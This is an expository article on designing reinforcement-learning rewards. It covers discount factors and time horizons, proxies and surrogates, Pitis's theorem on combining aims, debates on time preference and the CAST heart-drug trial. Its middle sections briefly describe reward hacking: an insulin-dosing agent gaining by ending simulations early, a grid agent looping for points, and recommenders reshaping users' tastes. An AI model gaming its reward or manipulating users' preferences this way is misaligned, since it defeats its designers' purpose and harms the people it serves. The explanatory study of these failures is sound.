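# Designing rewards in reinforcement learning: long-term well-being and short-term metrics in medicine, driving, hiring and chat assistants

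## What a reward function is and how it sets a time horizon

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. A rule called the reward function computes the reward, which is a number, after each action. Over thousands or millions of tries, the system shifts towards the behaviour that has earned the highest total. Researchers have applied the method to board games, drug dosing, driving and chat assistants. In each case somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and the results that are quick to measure are often not the ones people care about most. For example, a click can be recorded within seconds, but it is much harder to find out whether a year of clicking did anybody any good.

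One proposed remedy is a multi-horizon reward, which counts outcomes on more than one time scale, such as a patient's blood pressure tonight and survival three months from now. To judge this remedy, we need to know how a reward function gets its time scale.

### A running example: dosing insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which leads to chronic illness, and too much can lower it enough to cause coma or death. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a system trained to run an insulin pump for 30 simulated patients.

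Every five minutes the system receives a state, the information it uses to choose an action. Here the state is the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and the action is the size of the next dose, which may be zero. The simulator calculates how the dose and any meal the patient has eaten affect the body (the system isn't told about meals), then produces a new reading and a reward. The system's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network.

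Fox and colleagues used the negative of a published risk score for glucose readings as the reward. Readings of 70 and 280 milligrams per decilitre both give a reward of −25, though 280 is much further from normal. The score penalises low readings more steeply because low blood sugar does harm faster.

The system does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It learns to maximise a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

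G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward that follows the next action, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step the reward lies in the future. Fox and colleagues used γ = 0.99. At that value, a reading an hour (twelve steps) away keeps about 89% of its weight, one a day away keeps about 6%, and one a week away keeps less than two billionths.

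The sum starts afresh at every step, so next week the system will again be weighing the hours just ahead. Even for a lifelong disease, this short horizon causes no problems if good control over those hours also serves the patient in twenty years. It causes problems when short-term control conflicts with long-term health and the long-term effects come too late to count in the sum.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

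The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This total is called the effective horizon, and it is the usual measure of how far ahead rewards matter. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The weights shrink gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. A reward exactly one effective horizon away still has a bit more than a third of its full weight, and the weight falls to a tenth after about 2.3 horizons.

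The horizon in clock time also depends on the length of a step, so a paper that reports only γ doesn't give readers enough information to calculate it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper on a system that played a team video game, gives this horizon as T/(1−γ), where T is the length of a step. The table applies the formula to three step lengths: a tenth of a second, which is common in driving research; five minutes, as in the insulin pump; and one year.

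| Length of a step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (driving) | 1 second | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes (insulin) | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 1 year (fishing quotas) | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

So the same discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of a century in a fishery but ten seconds in a car. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends calculating how long a reward takes to fall to a tenth of its value. For a car at γ = 0.99, this takes 23 seconds, and a reward a minute away hardly counts.

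Changing the discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best, even when the rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a toy case where the left path gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right path gives 200 four steps later. At γ = 0.4, the 200 is worth only 5.12 at the start, so the left path is better. At γ = 0.5, it is worth 12.50, so the right path is better.

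Lengthening a horizon only part of the way can make a choice worse. In the other case, the left path again pays 10, while the right path pays nothing, then 50, then −50. Without discounting, the right path totals zero, so the left is better. The left also comes out ahead at γ = 0.2, because the 50 is too far off to count for much. But at γ = 0.5 the right path comes to 12.50 and beats the left, because the discount shrinks the later loss more than the gain.

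Researchers discount future rewards partly for mathematical reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a task that never ends would otherwise have an infinite sum of rewards, and that the standard methods are guaranteed to reach an answer when γ is below 1. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares discounting across biology, economics and machine learning. Biologists derive it from real hazards, such as the chance that an animal dies before it gets the reward, whereas the paper finds that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose γ for computational convenience.

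The insulin pump bears them out. Read as a hazard, its γ would describe a patient with a one in a hundred chance of dying every five minutes. Fox and colleagues arrived at 0.99 by trying values and keeping what worked, and nothing in that procedure is a judgement that a patient's health matters for eight hours. (Whether later well-being deserves less weight for its own sake is a separate dispute, which comes up when one system has to combine several aims.)

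Knox distinguishes the γ in the problem statement, which determines how the designers would score a finished run, from the γ in the learning algorithm, which can be lower because distant rewards make learning unstable. Knox would drop discounting from the problem statement in any task that has an end. The algorithm's γ is then a practical matter, and the best value depends on the task. When Samiei and colleagues had a simulated forager collect 40 items on a grid, horizons of 16 and 32 steps did better than the others they tried, including 512 steps and no discounting. In the Dota 2 experiments, a trained system won more often when its developers resumed training with a longer horizon, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tried, though the gains shrank at the longest horizons.

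### Bandit algorithms

Many deployed systems use something simpler than full reinforcement learning, such as a bandit algorithm, which treats each decision separately and ignores how an action changes later situations. According to *Beyond Ads* (2021), a paper on such algorithms in law and public policy, a bandit maximises the immediate reward, whereas full reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

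An insulin dose keeps working for hours, so the right amount now depends on earlier doses that are still active. Each dose also changes the right amount at the next step. Bandits, the simpler method, can use the current state to choose an action, and many do, but they cannot learn how that action affects the next state.

How far ahead an algorithm plans is separate from how long it waits for its reward. A bandit algorithm could choose between two treatments and receive its reward a year later, when the patient's health is known. It would learn from a long-term outcome but still treat every patient as an isolated case. Full reinforcement learning with γ = 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second plans only about a second ahead.

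### What the reward stands for

The true target is the outcome that designers care about, whether or not they train on it. For the insulin pump, it is presumably a long life in good health. No simulator can measure that every five minutes, so designers use the risk score of the current reading instead. A proxy is a quantity that designers measure or reward in place of the true target.

The risk score is a useful proxy. High blood sugar harms people over years, but the score penalizes it immediately, so a reward summed over only eight hours can still reflect harm in the distant future. The trained system cut the median risk from 8.34 to 4.24 compared with standard control algorithms, and the total time that the simulated patients spent with low blood sugar fell from 4,610 days to 6. Those are large improvements on the proxy, but how much they would improve health depends on how well the score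 tracks it and how well the simulator represents real patients. Testing a proxy against the outcome it stands for requires a different kind of evidence, such as the heart-rhythm drug trial.

What a reward function counts can set a time scale independently of γ. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, trained policies for setting yearly catches of walleye, a freshwater fish, in simulated Canadian lakes. They added up rewards over a thousand simulated years and compared different reward functions. One raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, so that steady catches scored better than rare huge ones, and nearly all the policies optimised for it fished at roughly the same modest rate every year. Another counted only trophy fish, those older than ten years. Under that reward, the best policy left the lake alone after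 an unusually large hatch, waited until that generation was 10 to 15 years old, and then took about three quarters of the fish in a burst, although nobody had programmed it to wait.

If the true target is somebody's well-being, designers also have to decide what well-being means. On one account, it is pleasant experience, which is naturally measured by asking people at many moments how they feel. On another, it is getting what one wants, so designers would have to record people's aims, check later whether they were fulfilled, and decide which wants count if they change. On a third, some things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and a say over one's own life, are good for a person whether or not they are pleasant or wanted. Designers would then need a list of these goods and a way to assess each one. The choice of account can change which policy looks better, since a strict insulin regime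 could score well on health but badly on how the patient feels during the day.

### How the long term drops out of a reward

A reward can fail to account for long-term well-being because its time horizon is too short, its proxy is wrong, or the system changes the person it serves. The cases that follow, from sepsis treatment to chat assistants, cover each of these problems, and several involve more than one.

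In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) simulated an ecosystem drifting towards collapse, with one management decision a year. Their trained system spent heavily at the start and did much worse than a simple fixed rule, but overtook it after about 200 years. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per year, a reward that far away has less than a billionth of the weight of an immediate one, so the later gains would have given the system almost no incentive to spend early.

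*Planning or Learning* (2026), a study of maintenance schedules, describes a learner that settled on doing no maintenance, which made its costs look good. According to the paper, discounting had made late failures count for less than immediate repair costs. This is plausible, but raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly changed the policy. Either a horizon of a thousand steps was still too short or the reward penalized failure too lightly, which would be a fault in the proxy. A short horizon does not always ruin a plan, however. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (2025) compared values of γ from 1.0 down to 0.1 over a 20-year plan. All of them eventually beat a benchmark that planned one year at a time, though the size and timing of the gains varied considerably.

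A longer horizon does not fix a wrong proxy. Knox gives a small example in which a system must cross a grid to reach a goal, and the designer gives it +1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Under the best policy without discounting, the system never reaches the goal. It steps away and back forever, collecting a point on each return, and a longer horizon only increases the total reward for doing this.

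Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. It can happen without a malfunction, because the system is doing what the reward function rewards.

Fox and colleagues noticed a loophole in their own reward function. Because every reward was negative, an agent could get a higher total by ending the simulation early, which happened when the patient's blood sugar reached an extreme. They added a penalty of 100,000 for that outcome. A constant risk score of 25 that continues forever adds up to a discounted total of only 2,500 at γ = 0.99.

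*Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a post from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, describes how a system alters surroundings that its designers assumed were fixed. This is hard to detect from the total reward, because the rewards may look fine. For example, a news recommender that learns from clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines. A learning thermostat may change how people in the house dress, which affects the temperatures it later learns from.

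The same can happen to tastes. If months of recommendations leave a reader wanting more of what the system can easily supply, later clicks and the reward will both go up, whether or not the reader is better off. A long horizon may do harm here, because changing someone's tastes takes time and raises the reward only later. A system that optimises total clicks over a year has an incentive to make that change, while one that optimises only the next click does not.

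## Work and play: combining aims that discount the future differently

The insulin pump had one aim and one discount factor. A multi-horizon reward has to combine several aims, and the future may matter more for some than for others. The obvious method is to give each aim its own discount factor, score each plan on every aim, and add the scores. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that an agent built this way can keep abandoning its own plans forever. The same problem arises whether the aims belong to one person or to several, such as a couple who share a household robot and differ in how patient they are.

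### An agent that never gets round to working

In Pitis's example, an agent has the same two options every day, work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 because the agent cares much more about playing today than later. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3, with γ = 0.9 because the benefits of work take time to arrive, so working tomorrow is nearly as good as working today. The value of a plan is the sum of its play and work rewards, each discounted at its own rate.

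| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Playing today adds 0.5, against 0.3 for working. Seen from today, playing tomorrow adds only 0.25, against 0.27 for working.

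The next day, however, the choice looks exactly as it did before. If the agent works out its plan afresh, play again pays 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays and puts off work until the following day. It does this every day and ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table. (Pitis calls this the worst possible outcome, but working for one day and then playing forever would score even lower, at 0.80.)

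The agent lacks time consistency, the property that a plan made today is still preferred when its later steps arrive. Economists have long known about this problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, and considered what would happen if people discounted the next fifty years at a higher rate than later years. People in 1928 would compare 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 would make the same comparison at the higher rate. Ramsey concluded that only a constant rate keeps successive generations in agreement.

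The combined discount rate for work and play falls as the delay grows, even though each has a constant rate. Something that served both aims equally would lose 30% of its value over the first day of delay, but only about 10% a day in the long run, when the aim with the higher discount rate contributes little to the total.

Merging the two rewards under a single discount factor doesn't produce the best plan either. Play gives more reward per day than work, so the best policy at any γ is to play every day. If the designer cuts the weight on play below 0.6, the best policy is to work every day. No choice of weights makes the agent play once and then work, because the state is the same every day and the policy depends only on the current state.

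### Why no fixed weighting works

Pitis proves that the conflict is general. The proof starts from a few requirements that sound mild.

Each aim and the combination must rank plans in line with expected utility. This means that every plan can be given a number so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average. It rules out, for instance, preferring both A to B and B to A, or changing which of the two is preferred because a third outcome might have happened instead. The rankings must also be time-consistent. Two plans that are equally good for every aim must be equally good overall, which is called Pareto indifference. The last two conditions are technical. The method must work for any set of aims, however much they conflict, and every aim must make some difference to the result.

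If the discount factors can differ, no combined ranking can meet all these requirements, except in trivial cases where the agent has too few distinct policies to choose from.

The proof combines two formulas. Expected utility and time consistency together imply that the value of a plan splits into what happens now and what happens later:

value today = reward now + γ × value of the rest of the plan, judged tomorrow

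This holds for each aim, with its own γ, and for the combination, with some combined discount factor γ_c. The other formula comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the aims and the combination all satisfy expected utility, and the combination respects Pareto indifference, then the combined value has to be a weighted sum (plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking):

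combined value = w_play × value for play + w_work × value for work

The weights are fixed numbers, the same in every state and for every plan.

Suppose two ways of carrying on from tomorrow are equally good for play but differ for work by an amount D, judged tomorrow. (Pitis constructs such a pair by choosing between policies at random with suitable odds.) There are two ways to calculate their overall difference, judged today. Discounting the difference for work and then applying Harsanyi's weights gives w_work × 0.9 × D. Applying the weights tomorrow and then discounting the combined difference gives γ_c × w_work × D. The two results must agree, so γ_c has to be 0.9. But the same argument with a pair that differs only for play shows that γ_c has to be 0.5. Fixed weights are therefore possible in general only if all the aims share one discount factor.

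One can reject a requirement instead of accepting the conclusion. Pitis notes that decision theorists have long argued over two of the requirements, time consistency and the rule about things that might have happened instead. But giving up time consistency brings back the agent that never works. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so the weighted sum can fail just because the couple disagree about how likely their robot is to drop the dishes.

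### Letting the weights change over time

Pitis's own way out is to drop an assumption that the list of requirements leaves unstated. The proof treats the combined preference as depending only on the current state, and so uses the same weights today and tomorrow. If the weights may depend on what has happened so far, all the requirements can hold together. The rule for updating them is short. After each step, multiply each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor:

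new weight = old weight × γ of that aim

In the example, both weights start at 1. After a day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Play is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. These are the same figures the agent calculated the day before, so it works, as it had planned. After ten days, the weight on play is less than a third of a percent of the weight on work, and the agent has no reason to play again.

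One extra number per aim is enough, so the agent doesn't have to remember its entire history, which would quickly become unmanageable because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Once the designer adds these numbers to the state, standard reinforcement learning methods work. Pitis allows discount factors to vary with the state and action, and the numbers then record something about the path the agent has taken. When the discount factors are constant, as they are for work and play, the numbers only track how much time has passed.

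### How long the first planner should rule

An agent with these weights sticks to the plan it made on day 1. If it planned afresh on day 100, it would again choose a day of play, but it keeps to the original plan, which gave very little weight to play on day 100. Pitis describes this as a dictatorship of the first period. If the agent serves a succession of people, or one person whose outlook changes, it imposes the first person's or outlook's discounting on all later ones.

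A designer could try to treat every day equally by choosing the policy with the highest average value over all days. Among policies that do the same thing every day, always working has the highest average, with a value of 3.00 each day. But playing on the first day and working after that would raise the first day's value to 3.20 and leave every later day at 3.00. This change improves one day and makes none worse, so refusing it seems perverse. Economists have shown that in an endless future it is impossible in general both to accept every such improvement and to treat all generations equally.

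Pitis proposes a compromise in which the first planner gives up control of the distant future. It loses little by doing so, because discounting means it hardly cares about that future. The first planner values playing once and then working for 30 days more than always working, whatever happens afterwards. One option is to let each planner keep control for a fixed number of days and then reset the weights. In the example, the agent would then play on the first day of every such period.

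Pitis prefers historical discounting, which gradually fades out the old weights. Each day's weights mix those carried over from the past, with a share η (eta), and those the current planner would choose, with a share 1 − η. At η = 1, the first planner determines the weights for all later days, and at η = 0, each day's planner sets that day's weights.

To show the effect, Pitis has the agent's preferences shift gradually over the first ten days, from constant play to an occasional day off, which is rewarded only after enough consecutive days without play.

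| η | What the agent does | Value to the first planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then once every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays once every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.90, the first planner gives up about 3% of the best possible value, and the later preference for occasional play takes over within about two weeks. This calculation covers only one toy problem, so it shows that the compromise can lose little value, but not that it usually does.

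The rule also has a gap, which Pitis marks as important, because the requirements determine only the ratio between the weights. Their absolute size depends on the combined discount factor γ_c, since the full rule multiplies each weight by that aim's γ divided by γ_c. Scaling all the weights together doesn't change a fully consistent agent's choices, but their size matters under historical discounting, where the rule mixes old weights with fresh ones of a fixed size.

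Suppose η is 0.90 again. If γ_c is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 while the old weight on play shrinks, and new preferences gradually take effect. If γ_c is 0.5, the weight on work grows by more than 60% a day. It soon far exceeds anything that later planners add, so the first planner's preferences dominate forever after all.

Pitis mentions several ways to set γ_c, such as taking the highest of the individual discount factors or making the weights add up to 1 at every step, but does not choose between them. How to set it is a normative question about how much say each planner should have, and Pitis warns against accepting an answer "just because it seems to work".

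### Learning values on several time scales at once

Several algorithms from 2026 learn values for many discount factors at once. The one closest to Pitis's remedy is in *Decoupling Time and Risk* by Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), who were interested in hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, the weight on a reward falls steeply at first and more slowly later, so someone may take $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow, yet prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. A weighted sum of ordinary discount factors can approximate this pattern, so an agent can learn one value for each factor and take the weighted sum of those values.

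An earlier method, from 2019, used the same weights at every step, which makes the agent start its plan afresh each time, like the agent that never works. Moghimi and colleagues instead multiply each weight by its discount factor as time passes, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This is Pitis's rule, with one of the options Pitis lists for γ_c. They tested both versions on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game, and the time-consistent version did better in 39 games. The average improvement was 39.89% but the median was 18.14%, because a minority of games with very large gains pulled up the average. The advantage remained when they told the inconsistent agent how much time had passed, which suggests that consistency itself made the difference.

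Both agents in that comparison used the same hyperbolic curve, so the result is not evidence that the curve is a good choice. In another of their experiments, a simulated investor could pay for one goal halfway through a period and another, worth twice as much, at the end. A risk-neutral investor was considerably more likely to pay for the early goal under hyperbolic discounting than under ordinary discounting. This may be a mistake or may reflect what the investor wants, depending on the investor, and the algorithm works equally well with either preference.

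Other work has only one aim and uses extra time scales to learn how to achieve it. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) trains systems to reach distant goals, such as the far end of a maze, from recorded data alone. Distant goals are difficult because discounting gives all faraway positions nearly the same value. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99. At 1,000 steps from the goal, the value is roughly −100, and moving ten steps closer improves it by only about 0.0005. A neural network's ordinary errors are larger than that, so the system can't detect whether it is getting closer.

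Treating every ten steps as one raises the improvement to 0.37, but the system can then no longer tell whether it is three or seven steps from the goal. Dutenhefner and colleagues prove that the best group size grows with distance from the goal, so no single size suits every position. Their method learns values for many group sizes at once and gives the most influence to whichever shows the clearest progress. On a standard set of navigation and robot-arm tasks, its average success rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the strongest method with a fixed group size.

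*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) mixes five discount factors according to how clearly one action stands out as the best. It relies more on long horizons when the choice is clear and more on short ones when it is not. On average, it took 6.0% fewer steps to get a weak car up a hill by rocking back and forth, and 2.1% fewer to swing up a jointed arm, than the best alternative for each task with its discount factor picked in hindsight. Both tasks give a reward only after a long delay. Where a single horizon was already good enough, mixing helped little and sometimes did slightly worse.

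Performance also depended on how the horizons were weighted. On the car task, the car took about 217 steps on average when the same five discount factors were mixed equally, against 204 with the adaptive weights. Albelaihi and Altahhan judge the weights by how fast the car gets up the hill, which they can do only because the task has a single, undisputed goal.

Samiei and colleagues' foraging experiments showed that the best horizon depends on the task. They also built a system that learns how much weight to give each of ten discount factors, and switched it between three tasks: foraging, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and collecting a large reward that disappears after a while, then picking up some small ones. The system scored between 36 and 40 points throughout, close to the score of the best single discount factor for each task. In the last task, it always got the large reward but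 often missed some of the small ones, and in five of the runs it had settled on discount factors that do worse when used alone.

Samiei and colleagues used the total reward, without discounting, as the standard for adjusting their system's weights. The system learned to mix short and long horizons in whatever way best predicted that total. This standard is natural enough for points in a game, but applied to a person's well-being, it would count a good day next year as much as a good day tomorrow.

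### Whether later well-being should count for less

Philosophers disagree about whether that is right. Many moral philosophers have rejected pure time preference, which means giving later well-being less weight merely because it is later. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought it self-evident that the timing of an experience is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* recounts that Jeremy Bentham counted nearness in time among the things that make a pleasure valuable, while Sidgwick accepted this only to the extent that nearness reduces uncertainty. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference.

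Parfit made the most detailed case in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, arguing that many of the reasons people give for discounting are good but concern something other than time. Later generations may be richer, so an extra dollar does less for them. Money received early can earn interest. Each of these reasons justifies a discount only where it applies. If an airport destroys a stretch of beautiful countryside, the people who would have enjoyed it in twenty years lose as much as those who would have enjoyed it next year, because enjoyment, unlike money, can't be invested to earn interest.

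Uncertainty is the most important of these other reasons. Predictions about the distant future are more likely to be wrong, and it makes sense to care less about a harm that will probably never happen. But that doesn't mean the harm would matter less if it did happen. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs 250 million deaths in 400 years. Parfit thought it might be reasonable to believe that distant deaths are very unlikely, for example because someone will have found a cure by then, but indefensible to believe that they matter so much less. Uncertainty also doesn't grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a constant discount rate misrepresents it.

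The two kinds of discounting can lead to very different policies. In the debate over climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and discounted well-being only for the risk of human extinction, which he put at 0.1% a year. William Nordhaus used a rate of 1.5%. After a century, well-being keeps about 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and about 23% at Nordhaus's.

Suppose the discount factor of 0.5 for play represented a 50% chance each day that play would permanently stop being fun. The best plan would then be to play for as long as it is fun and work after that. The agent would never want to abandon this plan, because it would know each day whether play was still fun. Representing the risk in the state instead of in a discount factor removes the conflict between today's plan and tomorrow's.

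Some defences of time preference apply only within a single life. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, and a person wants good things sooner, then that preference seems to count like any other. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a post on an economics blog, makes this argument and compares the preference to supporting a basketball team, which also needs no justification. The post adds that the argument fails between generations, since different people are involved. The first planner's problem also arises within one life, because the person who has to live with the result at sixty may not share the preference he or she had at thirty.

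Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that the best justification for discounting one's own future is roughly that less of oneself will be around to enjoy it, as memories, plans and character change. But he also argues that the standard version of this idea leads to preferences that others can exploit. This version gives people two reasons to care about their future selves: direct psychological links, which fade over the years, and membership of the same unbroken chain of such links, which does not fade. Concern based on both falls quickly at first and then levels off, so, like the combined value of work and play, it has no constant discount rate. Preferences can then reverse as time passes, and someone whose preferences reverse can end up paying to make a trade and paying again to undo it.

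In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Mogensen defends time preference between generations as a form of loyalty to family. People may care more about their spouses than about strangers without thinking that strangers matter less, Mogensen argues, and they may likewise care more about their children than about their great-grandchildren. Parfit had objected that such partiality should level off, since it is hard to see why we should care less about the sixteenth generation than about the fifteenth, and that it doesn't justify discounting grave harms. Mogensen replies that family ties do affect how we think about harm, since it seems worse to divert a runaway trolley towards one's own child than towards somebody else's. Even if this is right, it only supports caring less about more distant relatives, so it gives a hospital or a company no reason to care less about the same patient or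 customer next year.

Another objection is mathematical. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) report that the economist Kenneth Arrow reluctantly accepted Tjalling Koopmans's argument that no satisfactory ranking of infinitely long futures can treat everyone's well-being equally. This is a serious problem for theories about all future generations, but less of a problem for a course of treatment or a human life, which ends, so we can add up the well-being of each day.

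If Sidgwick and Parfit are right, designers could remove pure time preference from every aim, put the risks into the state, and use the same discount factor throughout. Pitis's theorem would then no longer prevent them from combining the aims, though Pitis points out that this means overriding the preferences people actually express. Using equal discount factors also changes the answer in the example. A day of play is then worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3 whenever they come, so the agent is right to play every day. A designer who finds that absurd would have to reconsider the two rewards and whether a day of work really does less good than a day of play.

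## The heart-rhythm drug trial: testing a short-term proxy for a long-term outcome

After designers agree on a discount factor, they must still decide what to reward, and they often have to use a proxy. Medical researchers also use proxies when they test drugs, because survival can take years to observe. Occasionally they have checked a trusted proxy against the outcome it stood for. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, is a famous case in which the proxy failed.

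### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical paper that retells the case, explains that doctors feared these beats because they can turn into fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that stops the heart from pumping. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that having more than ten extra beats an hour was associated with a fourfold higher death rate.

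The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, so doctors expected them to save lives, although earlier studies had not shown that they did. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the drugs by April 1989.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to find out whether suppressing extra beats prolonged life. An archived description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, sets out the design. Patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour with few or no symptoms, and had a weakened heart. Everyone first took a study drug openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main phase, in which researchers randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo without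 telling patients or doctors which. This design favored the proxy, because the comparison included only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had responded and entered the main phase. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) had died after an average of ten months, against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial and continued with a third drug, moricizine. They later stopped that part early, again because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

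In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, respectively, and all other causes killed 3 and 5. Echt and colleagues could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

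A surrogate is an early measurement that statisticians use in place of a later outcome when they judge a treatment. Ross Prentice proposed the standard criterion for a valid surrogate in 1989. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) restates it as requiring that treatment and outcome be independent once we know the surrogate and the patient's background characteristics. So if two similar patients have the same number of extra heartbeats, knowing that one of them takes the drug must not help us predict who will die. The same test applies to organ-failure scores in sepsis and to user ratings of chat assistants.

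Even a strong correlation between a surrogate and an outcome doesn't make the surrogate a reliable test of a treatment. The treatment may affect the outcome without affecting the surrogate, or something unmeasured may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, a badly damaged heart could produce extra beats and also kill the patient, and suppressing the beats would not repair it. That could explain why the drugs didn't help, but they also killed people, so they must have done some harm that the count of extra beats didn't measure. The count could also make a drug look less useful than it is. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, had improved survival in such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

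One remedy is to use several surrogates, in the hope that together they cover all the routes. Athey and colleagues combine them into a surrogate index, using two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who got the treatment and their short-term results, but not the final outcome. The other is a set of past records with short-term results and final outcomes, but no information on treatment. The index is the average outcome in the past records for people with given short-term results s and characteristics x:

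μ(s, x) = E[outcome | short-term results = s, characteristics = x]

In a randomised experiment, the estimated long-term effect is then a simple difference:

effect = average μ in the treated group − average μ in the control group

This equals the true effect under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same characteristics. The surrogates must meet Prentice's criterion. And people with the same short-term results and characteristics must have the same average outcome in the experiment as in the past records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets, since neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

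A hypothetical drug cuts the share of patients with arrhythmia from 50% to 10%. In past records, 8% of patients with arrhythmia died, as did 3% of those without it. The index therefore predicts mortality of 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 3% = 5.5% for untreated patients and 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.5% for treated patients. But this prediction leaves out the drug's toxicity, which adds 4 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death, with or without arrhythmia.

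| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmia | 50% | 10% |
| Mortality the index predicts | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| True mortality | 5.5% | 7.5% |

The index predicts that the drug saves two lives per hundred patients, when it actually causes two extra deaths. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. Here it occurs whenever the direct harm exceeds 2 points. More past records would only make the wrong prediction more precise, because none of those patients took the drug. A blood test for toxicity might help as a second surrogate, but only if some past patients had similar results for other reasons and died at a similar rate.

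### Checking surrogates against past experiments

If an old experiment ran long enough to record the final outcome, researchers can hide that outcome, predict it from the early results, and compare the prediction with what happened. Athey and colleagues did this with a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. They used the trial in Riverside, with 5,445 welfare recipients, as their experiment and took their past records from 13,725 people in three other places. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first year and a half of data predicted a rise of 6.1 points.

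Assuming that the effect seen over the first six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefit was large at first and then faded. The index could account for the fading because past records showed how much early employment mattered in the long run. It still needed enough early data, and with only one quarter it predicted 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have passed such tests, so that later studies of similar programmes can reuse them.

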